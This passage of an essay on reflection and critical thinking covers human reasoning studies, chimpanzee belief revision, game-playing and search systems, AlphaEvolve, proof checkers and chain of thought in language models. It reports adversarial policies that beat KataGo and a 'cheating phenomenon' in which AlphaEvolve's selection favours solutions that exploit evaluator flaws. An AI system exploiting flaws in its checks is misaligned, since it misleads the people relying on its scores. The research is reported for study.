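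Luria could not tell whether schooling, literacy or the new farms had made the difference, because all three reached the villages together. Scribner and Michael Cole separated literacy from schooling by studying the Vai, another people in Liberia. The Vai have their own script, which many learn from friends or relatives and use for letters and records. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that knowing this script did little for performance on such logic problems, but that English-language schooling helped, especially with explaining an answer. Literacy alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the skill Luria was testing.

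Rewording a question can bring out the skill even in people who haven't been to school. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris asked unschooled adults in Brazil to reason from unfamiliar premises. They did better when the premises described life on a distant planet, where their own experience obviously didn't apply. The new wording couldn't have taught them logic, so they must already have had an ability that the plain question didn't bring out. The benefits of discussion don't depend on Western schooling either. In 2016 Thomas Castelain and colleagues found that discussion improved reasoning among indigenous Maya in Guatemala.

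### Learning to reflect

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks people learn explicit metacognition from each other, much as they learn to read. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argued that many distinctively human ways of thinking come from culture, and in 2020 she and several colleagues applied the argument to metacognition. They accept that brains produce simple signals of uncertainty without teaching. For example, a child may hesitate over a sum, but needs an adult to ask "Are you sure?" to learn that hesitation can be a reason to check. Language models likewise learn the wording of reflection from human-written text.

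If Heyes is right, metacognition should respond to training, but the direct evidence that it does is weak. In 2019 Jason Carpenter and colleagues reported that feedback made people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even on a task they had not practised. Martin Rouy and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with a fairer payment scheme and found moderate evidence that the training did not work. Parents and teachers can train children for years rather than weeks, so this result doesn't refute Heyes, but the evidence for her account is still largely indirect.

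There is much more evidence on teaching critical thinking. Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 341 results in a 2015 meta-analysis and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, that gain would move an average student to the 62nd percentile. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all helped, and programmes that combined the three did best. The benefit of discussion also fits Mercier and Sperber's theory.

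In 2016, Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel estimated from 71 research reports that students' critical thinking skills improve by 0.59 standard deviations during an ordinary college education, enough to take an average new student to the 72nd percentile of new students. Their disposition to think critically improved by a similar amount. Colleges that made a special effort to teach critical thinking across the curriculum did not necessarily produce larger gains in the long run.

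The second figure is larger partly because Abrami's team measured the effect of particular teaching methods, while Huber and Kuncel measured all the change between the start and end of college. Their figure may include the effects of growing older and of weaker students dropping out. Neither figure measures how far the skills carry over to daily life. They do show that critical thinking can improve considerably in people whose brains are no bigger than before, so a large brain can't be the whole explanation.

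### Chimpanzees and the stone in the box

In 2011 Mercier and Sperber wrote that there was no evidence of reasoning in nonhuman animals. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) may provide such evidence. The researchers hid food in boxes at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda and gave chimpanzees clues about where it was. Between 15 and 23 animals took part in each of the five experiments, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

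1. Fifteen chimpanzees got a strong clue for one box, food visible through a window, and a weak clue for another, a rattle when the experimenter shook it. They chose a box after the first clue and chose again after the second. They changed their choice much more often when the strong clue came second.
2. The rattle now served as the strong clue, and the weak one was a trail of food leading to the other box. The chimpanzees again switched mainly when the strong clue came second, so they judged the rattle by what it was up against.
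3. One box had a window, one rattled and a third had no clue. The experimenter took away the box with the window, and the chimpanzees usually chose the one that had rattled. They had kept track of the weaker clue as well as the stronger one.
4. After choosing between a box they had heard and one in which they had seen food, the chimpanzees got a second sound from the first box. They were more likely to switch to it if the sound was a new piece of food dropping in than if it was the same rattle again.
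5. Twenty-two chimpanzees chose the box with the better clue and then learned something about the clue itself. If they had followed a rattle, the experimenter took either a stone or a leaf out of the box. If they had seen food through blurry glass, the experimenter revealed either a pane with a picture of an apple on it or a clear pane. The chimpanzees switched more often after the stone or the picture, each of which gave another explanation for the clue.

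Jan Engelmann, who designed the experiments, told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that the animals followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that rational choices were two or three times as frequent as others, which would be 67 to 75 per cent of choices. Both are well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two boxes.

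*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* compared several explanations for the animals' choices. According to its data files, the alternatives to rational revision in the first two experiments included sticking with the first clue, following the latest one and attending only to the strongest. The researchers also checked whether the chimpanzees were just picking the nearest box. Some doubts remain about individual experiments. In the fourth, a second drop might suggest a second piece of food, so a chimpanzee might switch because it expects a bigger meal.

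Revising a belief doesn't necessarily require thinking about it. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* points out that an amoeba following chemical signals to food also responds to evidence, and Engelmann expects many other animals to pass the first two tests. The fifth test is harder to explain without such thinking. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in the study, told Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* that it shows a kind of rationality that the first two don't, because the chimps had to keep track of their original evidence.

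Even the fifth experiment has a simpler interpretation. A stone accounts for the rattle, so food in that box becomes less likely. A chimpanzee could work this out by thinking only about what is in the box, without considering its own belief or the reason for it. The researchers also showed the stone or picture without any earlier clue, to test whether the animals simply avoid boxes containing stones or pictures. This control can't test whether they were thinking about their reasons or only about the box. The result is good evidence that chimpanzees understand when a clue has lost its value, but weaker evidence that they reflect on their own reasoning.

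### Checking the evidence, ignoring the partner

Going back to check evidence is a better sign of reflection in an animal. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) showed 18 great apes two rewards through windows in two boxes. After an ape chose the reward that looked larger, the experimenters turned the boxes to show a second view, in which lenses sometimes made the other reward look larger. The apes could choose again immediately or first peek in from the top, and they peeked more often when the two views conflicted. They also tended to look first in the box they had originally chosen, which suggests that they still had their earlier belief in mind.

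Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not, even though a three-year-old's brain is more than twice the size of an ape's. A three-year-old's brain is still developing, but the result makes it unlikely that size alone produces this kind of checking.

The results were different in a second experiment, where the conflict came from a partner. An ape or child saw the experimenter put a reward in one box and then watched a partner choose the other. Children of both ages peeked more often after a disagreement, but the 17 apes did not. The apes had noticed their partners' choices, because they followed them 63 per cent of the time when they had no information of their own, compared with about 90 per cent for the children. Perhaps the apes ignored the disagreement because they had little confidence in their partners, and not because they couldn't understand that a partner might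 know better.

A newer experiment, reported in the 2026 conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, supports this possibility. In it, 22 chimpanzees chose a box and then saw a competitor choose the other one. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had seen evidence than when only they had. The effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), so the experiment needs repeating. If the result holds up, chimpanzees can take account of what another animal knows, though they still don't ask that animal for its reasons.

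### The case for simpler explanations

In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (2024), Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf warned against reading too much into such behaviour. They examined an earlier experiment by Engelmann in which a falling stone could knock food off a platform. When the stone went into a forked tube, it could land on either of two platforms, and chimpanzees steadied both in 72 per cent of trials. But they also steadied both in 49 per cent of trials with a straight tube, when only one was in danger. Redshaw and Suddendorf suggested that the chimpanzees simply wanted both rewards, and that a tube exit above each one drew more attention to it. If so, an animal could act correctly without understanding that the stone would fall on one side or the other.

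In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) used a test with only one hidden reward. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, one of which contained a grape, and could then keep its choice or exchange it for half a grape. On average, nine chimpanzees took the half grape in 11 per cent of trials when they had seen where the whole grape went, and in 53 per cent when they had not. In a later version, the experimenter revealed what was in the other cup. The chimpanzees took the half grape in 71 per cent of trials if that cup had held the whole grape, and in 13 per cent if it had been empty.

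So chimpanzees can treat a guess as less reliable than something they have seen, and can update it when another possibility is ruled out. Jones and Call accept that the animals may have adjusted a rough probability instead of making a strict deduction. Correct behaviour rarely reveals which thought produced it, so Redshaw and Suddendorf's criticism also applies in a general way to the experiments with the stone and the picture, though it was not aimed at them.

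### What develops without language or school

The simplest form of metacognition, noticing that one doesn't know something, doesn't require language. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, find a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own thinking. For example, apes look into tubes more often when they haven't seen which one contains the food. The evidence for capuchin monkeys is unclear, although they have large brains for their size. Even honeybees, whose brains have only about a million neurons, avoid difficult choices in some experiments. However, an animal may be uncertain and act accordingly without knowing that it is uncertain, which Subias and colleagues regard as a central problem for the field.

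Chimpanzees can also weigh one piece of evidence against another, give up a belief when its support fails, and go back to check. This is more than many theories predicted, and it means that human language and schooling did not create critical thinking from nothing. But in these experiments the experimenters supplied the clues and the animals wanted the food, so they had good reason to pay attention. The results are stronger evidence that chimpanzees can revise their beliefs than that they tend to question them when nothing has gone wrong.

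Judging whether a source is reliable seems to be harder. In *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025), two-year-old children, dogs and pigs watched one person who always indicated the right hiding place and another who was right only half the time. When both people used a new gesture, neither the children nor the animals trusted the unreliable one less. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that adults do make this distinction. This doesn't prove that making it requires language, since two-year-olds differ from adults in many other ways and nobody has reported this test with chimpanzees.

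People need language for anything that involves stating a reason, such as asking a speaker why they should believe a claim, following an argument made by someone long dead, or writing down an objection and returning to it the next day. The unschooled villagers in Central Asia and Liberia had no trouble asking why they should believe a claim. School seems to add practice in reasoning from premises one doesn't believe, explaining answers in terms of those premises, and checking one's work when nobody has objected. Huber and Kuncel's results suggest that the disposition to think critically can also grow with education, although the gains might come partly from age.

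None of this research shows how people come to question their goals. The chimpanzees always wanted the food, and Luria chose the questions he put to the villagers. In the tests used in colleges, students mostly judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, not whether an aim is worth pursuing.

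## Machines that solve hard problems without reflecting, 2017 to 2026

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world chess champion by searching through an enormous number of possible continuations and judging positions by features that human experts had chosen. Later programs learned to judge positions for themselves, and some now play very well without explicit search. Chess computers have none of the schooling and conversation that seem to develop reflection in people. Such systems can get far without examining their own beliefs, but much depends on people or programs that do the checking for them.

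### A trained guess and a search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. AlphaZero chooses a move in four steps.

1. A neural network takes the position as input and produces a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess, and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
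2. The program plays out imaginary continuations. At each turn it favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far and that it has seldom tried.
3. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes this estimate in the average for every move that led there.
4. After many continuations, the program chooses a move according to how often it has tried each one.

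Suppose the first guess gives 60 per cent to capturing a queen and 10 per cent to a quiet rook move. The program searches mostly the capture at first and finds that the opponent can then force checkmate. The average for the capture falls, so the program turns to the rook move and plays that instead.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After the games, the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

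(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result and *v* is the network's estimate of it, so an estimate of 0.6 in a lost game makes the first term (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. In the second term, **p** is the first guess and **π** is the share of attempts that each move received in the search. This term is smallest when **p** matches **π**. The last term penalizes large network parameters, θ. The network thus learns to guess what a search would find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

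AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

### Is search a form of criticism?

AlphaZero considers a move, looks for a refutation and drops the move if it finds one, much like Dennett's Popperian creatures, which test actions in an inner model. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) even describes this kind of search as "self-reflection".

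That is fair if reflection includes any assessment of one's own moves. But AlphaZero never assesses the standard by which it judges them. The same network suggests moves and evaluates the resulting positions, so if it overrates a type of position, the search will favor moves that lead there. The exception is when a line of play reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. In terms of the beam problem, search detects errors in the steps but does not examine the premise that the network's evaluations are sound, or the goal of winning.

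### Chess without looking ahead

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first released as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network can play chess without an explicit search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, spending a twentieth of a second on each estimate. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years of continuous work. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters, similar in design to a language model, to predict these estimates. In a game, the program plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

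The program earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorising positions can't explain the result.

Against other programs, its Lichess rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Testing the same program with and without look-ahead is a better way to measure what look-ahead adds. They did this in a tournament between programs, using AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method.

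| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | Not applicable | 95.4% | Not applicable |

Search added 440 points to Leela's rating. By the standard rating formula, a player with that advantage scores about 93 per cent.

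The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. If several moves led to a forced win, it rated them about equally, so it could switch plans from one turn to the next and sometimes failed to win at all. Ruoss and colleagues solved this by adding an outside check, letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 per cent.

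A network may also do something like search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's network represents future moves. From its internal activity, they could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. Cruz (2025) found signs in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained may not work the same way, but "without search" is best read as "without a separate search program".

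The experiment shows that a system can play well without checking its moves at the time, as the Dreyfus brothers argued expert chess players do. But Stockfish had done a great deal of searching before the network played its first game, so the experiment doesn't show that the skill could have developed without moves being checked at some point.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and working out that shape by experiment is slow. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of the vast majority of proteins from their sequences (Rothman, *Starting at Go*, 2023). In the 2020 round of CASP, a competition in protein structure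 prediction, AlphaFold's second version scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Its developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold's predictions come with no explanation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that AlphaFold relies on complex statistical associations, adding, "We don't know what they are, but they seem to work."

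Two of AlphaFold's features resemble self-checking. It feeds its output back into the network three times to refine the structure, and it attaches a confidence score to each prediction, as *Deep learning in bioinformatics* describes. The score is a simple form of metacognition, and biologists can use it to see which predictions to trust least. But AlphaFold follows the same procedure for every protein and doesn't check whether the question makes sense. If a biologist enters the wrong sequence by mistake, AlphaFold will predict the shape of the wrong protein.

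AlphaFold and the chess programs are strong evidence that a system can solve very hard problems without reflection. Each handles only one kind of problem, or a few similar ones, so they are weak evidence about general intelligence.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a network with search. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

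The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

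Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and each one failed against newly trained attackers.

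- *Training on examples of the trick.* KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. A new attacker beat the resulting program in 91 per cent of games by a different trick, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more. Another used a larger ring to win 56 per cent of games against a later version, even with 65,536 search steps per move.
- *Nine rounds of attack and defence.* The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker still won 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. At 4,096 steps it won only 4 per cent, but the attacker from the last round won 42 per cent even at 65,536.
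- *A different kind of network.* KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small patches, which might make large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with another design, and it lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack.

The third result suggests that the network's design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistakes. KataGo learned to defend against any fixed attack once it had seen enough examples, which supports this explanation. The weakness therefore looks mainly like a gap in training.

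The lack of reflection helps to explain why the gap does so much damage. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the search relies on a network that wrongly treats the ring as safe. A person whose estimated chance of winning fell from 99 per cent to almost nothing in one move would have good reason to ask what they had misunderstood, and might avoid large rings in the next game. KataGo has no process that treats such a surprise as evidence against its judgment, and its network stays the same from game to game. However, Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that would update the program as it plays.

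A reflective player might still lose the first game. People had used KataGo for years without finding this weakness, so reflection doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a blind spot. But people can learn from a few examples and an explanation. Tseng and colleagues point out that even novices can easily learn to defend against the ring, while superhuman programs that trained on many examples still lost to variants of it.

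### Propose, test and keep the best

Game-playing programs get reliable feedback at the end of every game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system of the same name that also gets reliable feedback, in mathematics and programming, by pairing a language model with an outside checker.

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any proposed program and scores the result.
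2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and gives them to a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to them.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
5. AlphaEvolve keeps the best of those that work correctly and returns to step 2. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that it also preserves some variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

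This is Campbell's variation and selection, with a language model supplying the variations. Suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangles or four-sided loops. The evaluator counts the lines and subtracts points for each forbidden shape. The language model doesn't have to identify its bad proposals, because they get low scores and are discarded.

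In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually asked it for programs that search for a solution, not for the solution itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one call to the language model could produce a program that tested millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several.

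A good checker can make up for a weak proposer, at least on easier problems. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive language model with one that cost a fifteenth to a thirtieth as much. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the best published result for less money, a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

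The evaluator can rank the solutions it receives but can't show that a much better one exists. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve kept finding solutions well short of the best known. When the researchers added to the prompt that a better size was possible, without saying how to achieve it, AlphaEvolve improved immediately and eventually reached that size. Doubting that the current best solution is good enough is part of critical thinking, and here the researchers had to do it. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it.

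### Checking proofs by machine

A score is enough when the answer is an object that a computer can test, such as a pattern of lines. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which describes a benchmark of open problems, notes that most open problems instead require a proof that something holds in every case. No number of successful examples can provide such a proof.

Proof checkers fill this gap. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and accepts or rejects the proof regardless of who wrote it or how they found it.

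One of the 67 problems went through the whole process. The aim was to find the smallest possible set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime number and lines wrap around at the edges. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The set has at most

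¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

points, which for *p* = 13 is 697 out of 2,197. This slightly improved on the best known result. Deep Think, another Google system, proved that the formula was correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned that proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the researchers had to check it by hand.

In a much larger case, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This 1859 conjecture limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof arrived as about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain it. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The day after the proof arrived, two organisations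 that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it and expressed "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Mathematicians could accept the result quickly because they trusted the checker and didn't need to trust Claude's judgment. Finding the proof still involved some reflection. Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem, then steered the search towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Models can also find proofs through their own chain of thought, without a proof checker.

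Some mathematicians now treat a missing Lean proof as a reason for doubt. In December 2026, OpenAI published two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the mathematics behind one of them, noted that only the other had a Lean proof. "So maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), then invited readers to use their AIs to attempt the missing formalization.

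### When an outside checker is enough

An outside checker can replace much of a system's critical thinking when answers are easy to test and the test is reliable. The proposer can then be wrong nearly all the time, but the more often it is wrong, the more reliable the test has to be. Suppose one proposal in a million is correct, and the checker passes every correct proposal but also one wrong proposal in 10,000. Out of a million proposals, it will pass the correct one and about 100 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 1 per cent chance of being right. The arithmetic is the same as in the problem about testing for a rare disease.

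Selection can make matters worse because it favours proposals that exploit flaws in the test. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". In some of their problems, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator could check it only at certain points. A function that dipped below zero between those points would pass, and continued selection would preserve it. A person has to notice that the score no longer measures what they wanted and repair the evaluator.

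Even a perfect proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore first examined whether OpenAI's Lean statement matches the usual conjecture, with no hidden assumptions. A checker also verifies only what someone has formalized. *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while OpenAI says in its papers that there are infinitely many.

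People can design a checker that lets a system reject a false claim. *h1* (2026) describes how AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that relies on Lean, edits only marked parts of a file. One kind of mark lets it decide whether a conjecture is true or false before proving its answer. This is a form of premise-checking, but it works because a person anticipated that the conjecture might be false. The system could not change a premise that nobody had marked, such as a gauge reading.

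People write the test that scores AlphaEvolve's solutions, and writing a good one can take a lot of critical thinking. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but their problems came from published mathematics, where the objective was mostly clear. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions.

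For many important problems, no one can test an answer in time. A company that asks an AI whether to build a second factory can't build it a thousand times and keep the best result. If the forecast relies on a false sales figure, the AI or someone at the company has to notice before construction begins.

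## Self-checking in language models, 2022 to 2026

AlphaEvolve needs a separate program to reject its bad proposals. A language model can also improve its answers without an outside checker, by writing out steps before it answers. This text, called a chain of thought, often includes sentences such as "Wait, let me check that." A model can write such a sentence without checking anything, even though it reads like metacognition. To determine whether the model checked its work, researchers have to look at what happens to the errors.

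Chain of thought began in 2022 as a prompting technique, according to Quanta Magazine. Models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included worked examples or just told them to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write out their steps without being told to.

### Why writing out steps helps

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a fixed number of layers, each of which combines information from different tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare a transformer to a circuit of limited depth. Such a circuit can perform many operations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence, with each using the result of the one before.

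Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups, and the model has to say where it ends up after a list of swaps. The model can work on several parts of the list at once and combine the results, but a fixed number of layers can't handle a long enough list. Writing down the ball's position after each swap solves the problem, because each new token then depends only on the last position and the next swap. For swaps of cups 2 and 5, then 5 and 1, then 1 and 3, the model writes "5, 1, 3".

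Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much intermediate reasoning steps add to what a transformer can compute. Their results are for idealised transformers, and some of the limits depend on unproved but widely accepted conjectures.

| Tokens written before the answer | Rough number for a 1,000-token input | What the transformer can do |
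|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cannot follow every process like the cup swaps, or always tell whether two points in a network are connected |
| Proportional to the logarithm of the input's length | 10 | Hardly anything more |
| Proportional to the length | 1,000 | Follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cup swaps |
| Proportional to the square of the length | 1,000,000 | Tell whether any route leads from one point in a network to another |
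| Any polynomial in the length | 1,000 to some fixed power | Solve exactly those problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports experiments that agree with the theory, in which writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining a series of rearrangements, especially for networks with few layers.

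None of this requires self-criticism. A Turing machine follows its program without checking whether the program is right, and the list of cup positions contains no check. If the model wrongly writes 4 after the first swap, it will still answer 4 at the end, because the other two swaps don't involve cup 4. Writing down the steps does make checking possible, since the model can refer back to a mistake in the text. But better answers after a longer chain of thought are evidence only of more computation. Quanta Magazine mentions a 2024 New York University study in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots can't record where a ball is, but they give the network more places to compute in parallel.

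### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model called R1-Zero had learned to reflect on its reasoning without anyone teaching it how. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The training repeated four steps.

1. A prompt gives the model a problem in maths, programming or logic and tells it to write its reasoning first and then its answer.
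2. The model responds to the problem 16 times.
3. A program rewards each response for having the correct answer and for using the required format. The content of the reasoning earns nothing.
4. The training procedure makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the response's "advantage", which is its reward minus the average of the 16 rewards, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If four of the responses are correct and all 16 use the right format, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so training can reinforce a useless sentence in a correct response as strongly as one that identifies a mistake.

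R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its responses grew much longer, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. DeepSeek called this change an "aha moment", a phrase the model had used while solving the equation √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. After squaring both sides twice, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. In the extract DeepSeek printed, the algebra before this point is correct, and the new attempt begins with the same squaring. The extract shows the model reconsidering its work, but not correcting an error.

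DeepSeek took the episode as a sign that a model with the right incentives will develop reflection by itself. That would support the idea that critical thinking grows automatically with problem-solving ability. In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the base model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). They gave it 500 maths questions and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking", wording it had presumably picked up from internet text.

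Training did make such phrases more common in R1-Zero than in its base model. But Liu and colleagues found that responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The reflection may still have helped, because a model may reflect more on questions it finds hard. The researchers also identified a flaw in the training method that may partly explain the longer responses. The method divides each response's adjustment by its length, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token response receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong 100-token response. The model can therefore learn to write long wrong answers without learning to think more carefully.

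Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, also found that a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reflected in only 0.6 per cent of its answers to maths problems. When they gave it the beginning of a reasoning model's chain of thought, cut off just before the reasoning model had written "wait", it reflected in 18.6 per cent of cases. The base model therefore had some ability to reflect but almost never used it unprompted.

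### Where the word "wait" comes from

If reinforcement learning makes models discover self-checking, models that have never used words like "wait" should start using them as they improve. Kou, Hou and colleagues tested this in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) by tracking the use of "wait" in models whose developers had released versions from several stages of training. They looked at 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait".

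The median gain in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of the 18 runs, "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One of these runs, Open-Reasoner-Zero, raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent. The trained model wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Phrases such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place.

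The gains in accuracy probably overstate how much mathematics the models learned. The base model for Open-Reasoner-Zero scored so low partly because the test used a prompt format that suited it badly. In one of Kou and colleagues' runs, a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 16.9 to 76.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues had already got 69.0 per cent from the same base model on the same problems by giving it only the question, so much of the gain may come from learning to cope with the format. The scores after training still show that models can solve most of these problems while almost never writing "wait".

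The exception was a model with 4 billion parameters, which began to write "wait" about 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that its base model's training data included reasoning text, and that reinforcement learning brought out a latent tendency.

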